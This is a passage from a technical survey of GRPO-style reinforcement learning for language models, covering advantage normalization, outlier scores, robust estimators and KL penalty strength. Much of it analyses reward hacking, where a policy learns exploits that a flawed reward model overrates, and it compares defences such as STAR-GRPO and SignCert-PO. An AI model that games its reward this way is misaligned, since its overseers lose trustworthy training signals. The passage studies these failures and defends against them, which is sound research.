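They first trained a minimal policy on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The policy could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. Under GRPO, it went to 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and to 1% for every category below. In a second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells, with real laboratory results as the outcomes. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

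| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy measures only whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, so it does not show the failure. In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training. Slow learning or a poor weighting of prompts would not readily explain why the update lowered the reward it was meant to raise. The simulated result was the same with one update per batch as with ten, and with loose or tight clipping of the probability ratio, which leaves division by the standard deviation as the cause.

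The damage depends on all forecasts in a group being scored against the same outcome. If each forecast in a large group were scored against an independent draw of the event, the same σ would apply to both outcomes, and the accurate forecast would still score best on average. Laboratory experiments and real-world events usually provide only one outcome per question.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the result when rewards depend on the rest of the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues studied a bonus for varied answers that leads training to settle on a mixture of two answers. They calculated that, in groups of four, the division would lower the probability of the more common answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. The effect does not vary steadily with group size. It nearly vanishes in groups of six, but in groups of eight the division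 lowers the probability from 0.792 to 0.713. On their survey task, the division made no clear difference with two samples per question, and with four it slightly increased the error, from 0.181 to 0.207.

### Alternatives to plain division

The smallest change is to enlarge the constant that implementations add to σ. With a constant of 0.1, the best honest response gets an advantage of 0.3/0.3 = 1.0 in the original group and 0.003/0.102 = 0.03 in the tight one. A lower limit on the divisor has a similar effect. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, combines such a limit with a gain that varies smoothly with the group's spread, and reports fewer spikes in gradient size. The constant or limit has to suit the scale of the scores, since 0.1 would be far too large for a reward model whose scores typically differ by 0.01.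 For forecasts, the constant restores calibration only if it is large compared with both σ₁ and σ₀, and the update is then almost the same as plain centring.

Dropping the division fixed the forecasts and improved the results of Li and colleagues, but prompts with widely spread scores then dominate the update. That is desirable if the responses really differ in quality, but a scorer that is erratic on some kinds of prompts also produces a wide spread.

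He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, keep a division but change the divisor. They divide the advantages by

( Σ |Aᵢ|^p )^(1/p)

with p below 2, where p = 2 amounts to GRPO's rule. They argue that this shrinks the influence of groups with flat rewards. It does so only in a limited sense. If every gap in a group becomes a hundred times smaller, the divisor does too, so the tight group would still get the same advantages as the original one. What a lower p reduces is the weight of groups whose advantages are all of similar size, compared with groups in which one response stands out. In their image-generation experiments, p = 0.8 gave the best results on three measures that were not part of the reward, at a small cost in the reward itself (0.372 against 0.379). But both p = 1 and p = 0.5 did worse than p = 2 on two of those three measures, so the evidence for 0.8 is thin.

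A trainer can also skip flat groups. *RAGEN-2* gives another reason to skip them, because the KL penalty and any bonus for randomness keep acting on a prompt even when its rewards carry no information. When Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance, the gradient from the rewards grew with the variance, while the gradient from these other terms stayed the same. They link this imbalance to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the question. Their filter keeps the prompts with the highest variance, adding them in order until they make up a chosen share of the batch's summed variance.

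With that share set at 90%, the filter kept an average of 3.2 of 8 prompts on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 12.9% to 23.6%. A separate test trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter had a success rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the model trained on the lowest-variance quarter.

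High reward variance is an imperfect sign of useful information, because randomness raises it too. On FrozenLake, a navigation task on slippery ice, the filter's benefit disappeared when Wang, Gui and colleagues made 80% or more of the movement random. The filter also reduced GRPO's success rate there by 5 points in a run where all prompts had similar variances, which gave it little basis for choosing between them. They add that a capable model might learn to inflate the variance of its own rewards.

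### When the division helps

Ge and colleagues argue for the division because it lengthens steps where the curvature is low, and their argument partly carries over to graded scores. Subtracting m doesn't change the average, so the second derivative of the mean score is E[ (r − m) ∇²π/π ], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again bounds it by σ times a factor that does not depend on the scores. A small spread therefore means a gentle slope and low curvature, and a long step is safe if the direction is right, which depends on the scorer. Li and colleagues conclude that the division helps when scores are reliable and harms when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

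Reliability here requires that small differences between scores reflect real differences in quality, which is doubtful for most learned reward models but plausible for, say, the fraction of unit tests that a program passes. It also requires that the scores not depend on a random event that the whole group shares. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiment, the laboratory results were real measurements and the scoring rule was exact, but a single outcome was still an unreliable guide to which forecast was better.

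Measured gains from the division come mostly from tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. *RAGEN-2* compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO on tasks scored by an automatic rule. With graded rewards, both methods reached peak success rates of 12.1% on Sokoban and 91.2% on a set of mathematics questions. On FrozenLake, where the reward is 1 or 0, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%. The ice makes FrozenLake's rewards random, but each attempt slips independently, so the randomness does not raise or lower the whole group's rewards together. Dr. GRPO's different treatment of response length may also have contributed to the gap.

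## What one extreme score does to the rest of the group

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when a group's scores lie close together. When one score lies far from the rest, the division shrinks the differences among the others. In the example group, the exploit narrows the gap between the best and worst honest advantages from 3.0 to 0.36.

### The ceiling on a single advantage

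GRPO's advantages in a group of G sum to zero, and their squares sum to G. Suppose one response has the advantage a. The other G − 1 advantages then sum to −a, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Hence

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, so |a| ≤ √(G − 1).

The ceiling is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.94 for a group of 64. The economist Paul Samuelson published this bound in 1968 in "How Deviant Can You Be?". A response reaches the ceiling exactly when all the others tie, as when one answer is right and the rest are wrong.

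To see what happens to the other responses, let the honest scores have mean h and variance v, and let the exploit score h + d. The mean and variance of the whole group are

μ = h + d/G and σ² = v(G − 1)/G + d²(G − 1)/G².

As d grows, σ grows in proportion. The gap between two honest advantages is their score gap divided by σ, so it shrinks to zero, and every honest advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1). *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit and uses it as the starting point for its method. The table shows the effect for the example group.

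| Exploit's score | Exploit's advantage | Best honest (1.3) | Worst honest (0.7) | Honest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no exploit | | +1.50 | −1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | +2.30 | +0.46 | −1.12 | 1.58 |
| 6 | +2.63 | −0.20 | −0.56 | 0.36 |
| 60 | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| limit | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |

Raising an exploit's score from 6 to 60 barely changes its advantage, but it shrinks the difference in advantage between the best and worst honest responses to a twelfth of its previous size.

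A single exploit shrinks the normalized gaps between honest responses less in a larger group. If 63 honest responses had the same mean and variance as these seven, an exploit at 6.0 would reduce the normalized gap between scores of 1.3 and 0.7 from 3.0 to 0.92, compared with 0.36 in the group of eight. However, a larger group is also more likely to contain an exploit.

### Two kinds of damage

The exploit raises the group mean, which can make good responses' advantages negative. The responses that score 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 are better than the average honest one, but they fall below the group mean once the exploit scores more than 1.8, 2.6 and 3.4 respectively. The exploit also increases σ, which shrinks the differences between honest responses' advantages, whether those advantages are positive or negative.

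Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so the exploit affects the honest responses' advantages only by shifting the mean. The gap between the best and worst honest responses stays at 0.6 however high the exploit scores. But nothing limits the exploit's own advantage. At 4.375, it is 15 times that of the best response in a group without an exploit, compared with 1.75 times under GRPO. Dividing by σ therefore limits how much the exploit can outweigh the other prompts in the batch, but it also shrinks the differences between honest responses on this prompt.

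A good honest response can get a negative advantage because of sampling error or because the reward model overrates an exploit. If the policy produces the exploit one time in a thousand, its average measured reward is 1.005, and the negative advantages come from sampling a rare group that contains the exploit. A better baseline can correct this error. If the policy produces the exploit one time in eight, its average is about 1.6, and every honest response scores below it. The baseline is accurate in this case, and the error is in the reward model.

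### What a median repairs

The median is the obvious replacement for the mean, because one extreme score barely moves it. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) samples one extra response so that the group has an odd number of scores and a single middle one, then subtracts this median from every score. The median response gets an advantage of zero, so the trainer can leave it out of the update. MC-GRPO also replaces σ with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median.

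Suppose a ninth response in the example group scores 1.0. The median is then 1.0 and the MAD is 0.2. The honest responses have advantages from −1.5 to +1.5, as they did without the exploit, but the exploit's score of 6 gives it an advantage of 25. A score of 60 would give it an advantage of 295.

No choice of divisor can fix this. For any centre c and any divisor s, the exploit's advantage is (6.0 − c)/s and the gap between the best and worst honest responses is 0.6/s. Their ratio, (6.0 − c)/0.6, does not depend on s. A divisor large enough to limit the exploit's advantage therefore makes the differences between honest responses negligible, while one small enough to preserve those differences leaves the exploit's advantage very large. Li, Tian and colleagues prove more generally that if the centre stays bounded, one of these two problems must appear as the extreme score grows.

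Centring rewards on a robust statistic such as the median also does not change what training maximizes. In a large group the median is nearly constant, and subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged. Centring on the median without dividing by the spread therefore reinforces the exploit as much, on average, as centring on the mean.

Kim's experiments test ways to reduce sampling noise in small groups. Kim compared the sign of each response's advantage in a group of two, four or eight with its sign in a pool of 128 responses to the same prompt. Medians produced fewer wrong signs than means for all three models tested, especially in groups of two and four. In a separate run with groups of eight, randomly reversing 5% of the signs lowered accuracy by about 4%. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. In the middle column, the trainer samples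 one extra response, still uses the mean, and drops the response with the smallest advantage.

| Responses in the update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra sample | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92 | 79.68 | 83.54 |
| 4 | 81.34 | 80.36 | 84.01 |
| 8 | 84.53 | 83.25 | 84.60 |

The extra sample alone does not explain the gains, although the paper's tables disagree on whether MC-GRPO's smallest run sampled three responses or four. A change in the weighting of prompts may explain part of them. With strictly right-or-wrong rewards, more than half of an odd-sized group shares the median score, so the MAD is zero and only the small constant that prevents division by zero remains. The majority answers then get zero, and each minority answer gets the same large advantage however the group splits. For a group of 2m + 1 responses, the finite-group formula for the effective objective gives a multiplier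 proportional to

1 − C(2m, m) · (p(1 − p))^m.

With three responses, a gain in success rate near 0% or 100% counts twice as much as a gain at 50%. Under GRPO with two responses, these gains count equally.

All of Kim's rewards came from mathematics verifiers with a narrow range of scores, so no response could receive an extreme score. Kim acknowledges that the benefit may not carry over to learned reward models.

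### Bounding the distance from the centre

Since rescaling cannot help, Li, Tian and colleagues bend the distances themselves. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, first estimates a robust centre. It splits the group into blocks, finds a centre for each block with a loss that limits the influence of distant scores, and combines the block centres with a refined version of the median. It then passes each response's distance u from the centre through the function

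χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is almost equal to u for small distances and never exceeds κ. Finally, it divides by the root mean square of the results. Unlike a ceiling on the raw reward, this limit moves with the group's centre.

The table applies five rules to the example group, using the plain median of 1.05 in place of RoVR-GSPO's more elaborate centre. The last column gives the exploit's share of the sum of squared advantages.

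| Centre and scale | Exploit | Best honest | Worst honest | Honest gap | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation | +2.63 | −0.20 | −0.56 | 0.36 | 86% |
| Median, root mean square | +2.81 | +0.14 | −0.20 | 0.34 | 99% |
| Median, MAD | +24.75 | +1.25 | −1.75 | 3.00 | 99% |
| Median, bounded with κ = 1 | +2.49 | +0.62 | −0.84 | 1.46 | 78% |
| Median, bounded with κ = 0.2 | +1.45 | +1.13 | −1.26 | 2.39 | 26% |

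With κ = 1, the bounded version restores the signs and about half of the honest gap, and both would hold even if the exploit scored 6 million. But the exploit's advantage hardly falls. Reducing it takes a κ close to the spread of honest scores, and at κ = 0.2 the result starts to resemble a ranking. Li, Tian and colleagues used κ = 1 for a reward model whose scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.165 within a group, so their setting was closer to the fourth row than to the fifth.

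A test of the calculation shifted one score up or down in each of 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses. The largest shift was 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved scores. After that shift, GRPO's formula kept 3.6% of the original contrast between the other responses, a robust centre alone kept 3.5%, and the bounded version kept 52%. With a shift a quarter as large, GRPO's formula kept 14.5% and the bounded version kept 52.9%.

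Training results are harder to interpret because RoVR-GSPO also changes how the trainer averages probability ratios over the tokens of a response. When trained against a learned reward model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored an average of 3.97 points higher on five mathematics benchmarks with RoVR-GSPO than with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio per response. The new advantages alone added 1.00 point, and the new ratios alone added 2.20. The full method also gained 2.08 points with a rule-based verifier, whose scores cannot include extreme outliers. Protection against extreme scores therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

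### Weighting responses by reliability

A scorer's output alone is not enough to tell whether a score of 6.0 marks an exploit or an excellent answer. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second score for every response, called the anchor. If the training score exceeds the anchor by more than a threshold, the response's reliability weight w falls exponentially from 1 towards 0.

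The weight w first reduces the response's influence on the group's centre and scale, then caps the size of the response's own advantage at w. The group's average weight also weakens the whole update when most of the responses look unreliable. Groups with too little total weight get no reward update.

The order matters, as a simple case in the paper shows. Seven responses score 0, and one with a weight of 0.01 scores far higher.

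| Where the weight applies | Exploit's advantage | Each honest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| After standardization | +0.03 | −0.38 |
| In a weighted mean and standard deviation, then again | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 | at most 0.0014 in size |

Reducing the exploit's weight after standardization stops the trainer from reinforcing it, but the trainer still penalizes the honest responses because of the exploit's score. Using a weighted mean and standard deviation reduces both the reinforcement and the penalty, but only in proportion to the square root of the exploit's weight.

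In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training score, from 0 to 1, by checking each answer against a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the anchor without seeing the rubric. The weight started to fall once the training score exceeded the anchor by 0.16, and at a difference of 0.3 it was 0.07. A third judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took no part in training. "Overclaim" is the share of positive criteria that the training judge credited and Claude did not.

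| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Overclaim | 0.246 | 0.220 |

STAR-GRPO's lower training score and higher independent score are what we would expect if it reduced reward hacking. But STAR-GRPO used a second judge and GRPO did not. The paper does not include a run of ordinary GRPO on the average of the two judges' scores, which would show how much the weighting adds.

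A control in the paper's other experiment suggests that this comparison matters. In that experiment, the reward model received the policy's token numbers without translation between the two models' vocabularies, so it scored a different text from the one a user would read. GRPO raised this faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6. STAR-GRPO trained on the score of the correctly decoded text and raised it by 1.8 points, but ordinary GRPO trained on the same score raised it by 3.2. STAR-GRPO's average weight never fell below 0.98, so the reliability weights rarely had much effect. These last two runs also averaged the loss over tokens differently, and each method had only one run.

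### Asking how easily a sign would flip

Ono and colleagues look for unreliable scores inside the reward model, which avoids the need for a second judge. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses the fact that a typical reward model ends in a linear layer: it computes a feature vector h for the response and scores it as w·h plus a constant. With centring only, the advantage of response j is w·(hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. Changing w by a vector δ changes this advantage by at most the length of δ times the length of hⱼ − h̄. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

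Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, which reduces the weight of responses whose advantage could change sign after a small change to the reward model. It sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch has Δⱼ below ε. The multiplier is negative for those responses, which reverses the direction of their update.

The size of a score cancels out of this test. Since Aⱼ = w·(hⱼ − h̄), the radius Δⱼ equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and hⱼ − h̄. An exploit has a small radius, and so looks suspicious, if it differs from the group mostly in features that the reward model does not score. If it differs mainly along w, its radius is large and its sign counts as highly reliable, even if its score is 6.0. In practice, responses with a larger radius still agreed with the gold reward model's signs more often.

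Ono and colleagues trained policies against small proxy reward models. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policies' responses over human-written reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
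| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO's gains were largest where Dr. GRPO did worst. In the second row, a rival defence that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO also needs a KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed under both it and Dr. GRPO when the coefficient was 0.001. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's evaluations, which someone training a model would not normally have.

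Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error on one response can shift the group mean and flip the signs of the other responses' advantages. SignCert-PO's multiplier acts only after this has happened and does not repair the mean.

### Do zero-sum advantages prevent reward hacking?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *ERPO* that normalization within the group already prevents reward hacking. ERPO gives each token its own advantage, with extra weight where the model is uncertain about what to write next. It then standardizes all the token advantages in a group, so they sum to zero and have a variance of 1. Yu and colleagues argue that this stops a model from inflating its total advantage, because a gain at one token requires an equal loss elsewhere in the group.

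Reward hacking can occur even when advantages sum to zero. It requires only that exploits get higher advantages than honest responses, which can happen at every step without the total growing.

Suppose all honest responses score the same, the exploit scores higher, and the policy initially produces the exploit one time in eight. In a large group, GRPO's advantages have mean 0 and variance 1 at every step. Let each step multiply a response's probability by exp(0.1 × advantage), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If p is the exploit's current probability, its log-odds rise by 0.1/√(p(1 − p)) per step, which is at least 0.2. The exploit's probability passes 50% at the ninth step and 99% at the 23rd.

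Ono and colleagues' experiments support this. Dr. GRPO's advantages also sum to zero in every group, yet its proxy reward kept rising while its gold reward collapsed. On the instruction task, both policies ended up worse than before training. Yu and colleagues tested ERPO only on mathematics with verifiable answers and did not measure reward hacking, so their experiments do not support the claim either.

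Because advantages within a group sum to zero, they favour exploits once exploits dominate the group. Tian and colleagues point out that such advantages cannot push down every member of a group of only exploits. If seven exploits score between 5.7 and 6.3 and one honest response scores 1.0, GRPO gives all the exploits positive advantages, from +0.20 to +0.56, and gives the honest response −2.63.

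## Batch-wide statistics and the strength of the KL penalty

A group of eight scores gives a rough estimate of the mean and a rougher one of the standard deviation, and one response that exploits the reward can distort both. Many trainers therefore compute one or both statistics over the whole batch, often about a thousand responses, or keep a running average over many batches.

### What a shared divisor changes

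In large groups, the expected update is the sum over prompts of ∇m/s, where m is a prompt's mean reward and s is the divisor used to normalize its rewards. If every prompt has the same s, it factors out of the sum and changes only the length of the step. If each prompt has its own s, fixed for the whole run, the objective becomes the sum of m/s, which gives more weight to prompts with a small s. In GRPO, s also changes as the policy changes, so with graded scores the update has no fixed objective.

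*SeeUPO* (2026) proves a version of this for its own algorithm, showing that standardizing over the batch leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while factors that vary between prompts break the algorithm's convergence guarantee.

A batch-wide s is shared by all prompts in a step but changes between steps. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the share of right answers rises from 50% to 98% during training, s falls from 0.5 to 0.14, so dividing by s scales up late steps 3.6 times as much as early ones. A running average smooths such changes, but running standardization can fail under PPO, as the next section describes.

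Sharing the mean across the batch does more harm than sharing the divisor. The batch mean is a valid baseline, but it leaves the difficulty of the prompt in the advantages. Suppose the policy solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The rewards then have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Differences between answers to the same prompt account for only 0.09 of that variance. The remaining 0.16, or 64%, comes from the difference in difficulty between the prompts, which is noise when learning which answers are better.

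*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods. One samples a single response per prompt and standardizes over the batch. The other samples a group of responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean, and standardizes the results over the batch.

Their case against GRPO includes a proof that its advantages are biased. Part of this bias is only a difference in scale, since even dividing by the exact standard deviation would count as biased under their definition. The more important part arises because each response's own reward enters its divisor, which compresses extreme rewards. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, their formula gives a root-mean-square divisor of 0.875σ for a response with an average reward in a group of eight, but 1.32σ for one that scores three standard deviations above the mean.

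That compression also limits the damage from an exploit. The table shows the exploit's advantage and its share of all squared advantages in a batch of 128 groups of eight, where one is the example group and the others have the honest spread of 0.2.

| Divisor | Exploit's advantage | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 2.63 | 0.7% |
| Batch standard deviation | 17.7 | 30% |
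| None | 4.375 | 30% |

The exploit also raises the batch's standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.25, which shrinks the advantages in all the other groups by 19%. Batch-wide normalization is robust to the chance fluctuations of small groups, but it gives a single extreme score far more weight than GRPO does, even though Hu and colleagues call it robust to outliers.

### Controlled comparisons

The experiment by Ge and colleagues that favoured GRPO's division at 1.5 billion parameters had a third arm, which subtracted the group mean and divided by the mini-batch standard deviation.

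| Final accuracy (%) | Group divisor | Batch divisor | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K easier problems | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K harder problems | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 7B, training problems | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

The batch divisor did slightly better than no division in the first three rows, by margins close to the variation between random seeds. A shared divisor can still make a small difference, because the optimizer does not fully cancel a factor that changes over time.

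In *Part I*, a comparison of common training tricks, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite ranking. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using groups of eight responses and batches of 1,024. With the group mean as baseline, the batch divisor clearly beat the group divisor. They attribute this to the batch divisor's smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. They report only one learning rate for all their experiments, and a lower rate might have given the group divisor some of the same benefit.

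They also found that removing the standard deviation helped on easy problems. There the policy soon gave nearly uniform answers, so the spread of rewards collapsed and dividing by it destabilized training. On hard problems the spread stayed high and the division made little difference.

In the largest comparison, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with no KL penalty. They report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that group division, batch division and no division performed similarly. They chose batch division for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because it was marginally better and theoretically sound. When they reverted one component of ScaleRL at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most variants reached a similar final pass rate and differed mainly in how fast they reached it. *Magistral* (2025), which describes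 the training of Mistral's reasoning model, also found no significant difference between the three options in test performance or response length, and chose mini-batch division.

For right-or-wrong rewards, then, the choice of divisor seems secondary. There is more reason to avoid dividing by each group's spread when rewards are graded, because the spreads vary more between groups. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these spreads can differ by orders of magnitude in simulated control tasks, and uses GRPO without the division for its main results on those tasks.

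Two recent recipes for graded rewards also drop the group divisor:

- *CUA-Gym* (2026) trains agents that operate computers, using Qwen3.5 models with up to 397 billion parameters. It subtracts the mean of 16 attempts and stops there. Its rewards already lie between 0 and 1, and it warns that dividing would amplify noise in near-uniform groups.
- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the group mean and multiplies by 6 for every prompt. In its diagnostic comparison, this gave faster improvement and higher peak rewards than dividing by the group's standard deviation.

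A shared divisor works well only when rewards are on a common scale. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trains several language models that play different roles in a search task. Pooling their reward statistics worked poorly. Giving each model its own mean or its own standard deviation improved results substantially, and the standard deviation helped more. Using both worked best.

None of these comparisons measures reward hacking. Hu and colleagues come closest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model built from about 700,000 human preferences. Under GRPO, the reward and the KL divergence both rose quickly, which they interpret as hacking. Under REINFORCE++, the KL divergence rose much less. But the two models scored almost the same on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, at 46.8 and 46.7, so the extra divergence did no visible harm. The methods also differed in group size, baseline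 and where they apply the KL penalty.

Their clearest result is that batch-wide normalization reduced overfitting when the training set was only 30 competition problems. On the first attempt, the model trained with GRPO solved 95% of those problems and none of the next year's, while the model trained with batch-wide normalization solved 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, the GRPO model solved 0.4% of the next year's problems and the other model solved 40%.

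### The penalty in units of reward

A shared divisor rescales the reward term but not GRPO's KL penalty, so it changes how strong the penalty is relative to the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so removing GRPO's division by σ while keeping the same β makes the penalty at least twice as strong relative to the reward. *Plan-R1* points this out and restores the balance with a fixed constant.

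For one prompt and a fixed divisor s, the trainer maximizes

E[r]/s − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. As in Mroueh's analysis, the solution reweights the reference model exponentially:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/(βs) ).

Multiplying the objective by s gives E[r] − βs KL, which the same policy maximizes. Each nat of divergence therefore subtracts βs points of reward.

The seven honest responses in the example group have a reward standard deviation s of 0.2, so with β = 0.05 the KL coefficient in raw reward units, βs, is 0.01. Adding the exploit raises s to 1.66 and βs to 0.083. The penalty becomes about eight times as strong, but it restrains the exploit no more than it previously restrained the best honest response. The exploit leads the middle honest response by 5.0 points, while the best honest response previously led the worst by 0.6 points. Each gap equals 3.0 standard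 deviations, so in both cases the solution multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower by e^60. The stronger penalty does shrink the differences between honest responses, reducing the factor for the best over the worst from e^60 to about 1,350.

The effective KL coefficient, measured in raw reward units, is βs, so it also changes as the policy changes. Suppose β = 0.05, every honest response scores 1.0, the exploit scores 6.0, and p is the exploit's probability. In a large group s = 5√(p(1 − p)), so βs rises from 0.083 at p = 1/8 to 0.125 at p = 1/2, then falls to 0.025 at p = 0.99. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy settles on the exploit. Some trainers adjust β during the run to hold the KL divergence near a target. Because the same β applies to every prompt, this compensates for a shared divisor but not for divisors that differ between prompts.

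A divisor for each prompt is equivalent to a KL coefficient for each prompt, and Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use this equivalence deliberately. They prove that maximizing pass@k under a KL penalty has the same solution as maximizing the plain success rate with the coefficient

β / ( k(1 − p)^(k−1) ),

where p is the success rate at the solution. For k = 8, the coefficient is 0.26β on a prompt that ends at 10% and 16β on one that ends at 50%. The penalty therefore holds back prompts that the model already solves often. GRPO's division weakens the penalty at both extremes, including on prompts that the model nearly always solves.

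*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) measures the same effect by how far the solution drifts from the initial model. When β is large, this divergence is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw right-or-wrong rewards, where p is now the initial success rate, and about 1/(2β²) with standardized rewards. With raw rewards, the model therefore drifts about a twenty-fifth as much on a prompt with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% rate, while with standardized rewards it drifts about equally on both.

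The calculation changes if the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardizing, as the single-response version of REINFORCE++ does. The divisor then applies to both parts, so one nat of divergence still offsets β units of reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) treats subtracting first as a flaw when the divisor comes from the group, because the strength of the pull towards the reference model then varies between prompts. But for any one prompt, subtracting first keeps the trade-off between reward and divergence fixed, which a separate penalty does not.

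Combining a KL penalty in the reward with per-group normalization causes a more serious problem when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. Only the penalties then differ, so the group's standard deviation is β times the standard deviation of the log-probability ratios. Dividing by it cancels β, and the standardized advantages pull the policy towards the reference model at full strength, however small β is. A batch-wide divisor avoids this as long as other groups still have varied rewards.

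### GRPO's stationary policies

The exponential formula assumes that the penalty's gradient is that of KL(π‖π_ref). Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO's gradient is different. For each sampled response, GRPO computes

D = u − log u − 1, with u = π_ref(y)/π(y).

The average of D over the policy's own samples is KL(π‖π_ref), as intended. But the trainer differentiates D with the samples held fixed, which ignores the effect of the weights on which responses appear. Since the gradient of D is (1 − u)∇log π(y), its average is

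E[ (1 − u)∇log π(y) ] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

This is the divergence in the other direction. (Vojnovic and Yun call it the reverse KL divergence, while Hu and colleagues use that name for KL(π‖π_ref).)

At a stationary policy, the pull of the advantages balances the penalty. Let a(y) be the advantage that y can expect, with an average of zero. For every response that the policy still produces, a(y) = β(1 − u), so

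π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − a(y)/β ).

In a large group, a(y) is (r(y) − μ)/σ, and βσ again acts as the coefficient. The table compares the success rates at which training settles under this formula and under exponential reweighting. The comparison is for large groups, right-or-wrong rewards and a reference model that succeeds 10% of the time, and it ignores ratio clipping.

| Penalty | Division by σ | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
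|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | no | 23% | over 99.99% |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | yes | 45% | over 99.99% |
| GRPO's | no | 32% | 95.5% |
| GRPO's | yes | 59% | 99.8% |

When β is small, GRPO's penalty preserves more of the wrong answers, because KL(π_ref‖π) grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response that the reference model gives approaches zero. The penalty is much weaker against responses that the reference model almost never gives. When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the success rate settles at 1/(1 + β²) or higher for any nonzero success rate of the reference model. At β = 0.04, a common default, this lower bound is 99.8%.

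This matters for exploits that are rare at the start. Suppose only an exploit passes the verifier, and the reference model produces it once in a trillion responses. Without the division and with β = 0.05, exponential reweighting leaves the exploit's probability at 0.05%, while GRPO's penalty lets it settle above 95%. A real run would probably never reinforce the exploit, but because it would never sample so rare a response, not because of the penalty.

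Trainers can restore the intended direction in two ways. Vojnovic and Yun multiply D by the ratio of the new probability to the old one before differentiating. The group version of REINFORCE++ replaces D with ½(log u)², whose gradient has the right average. Hu and colleagues add that GRPO's version is noisy, because u becomes enormous when a response is far less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

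### Heavy-tailed reward errors

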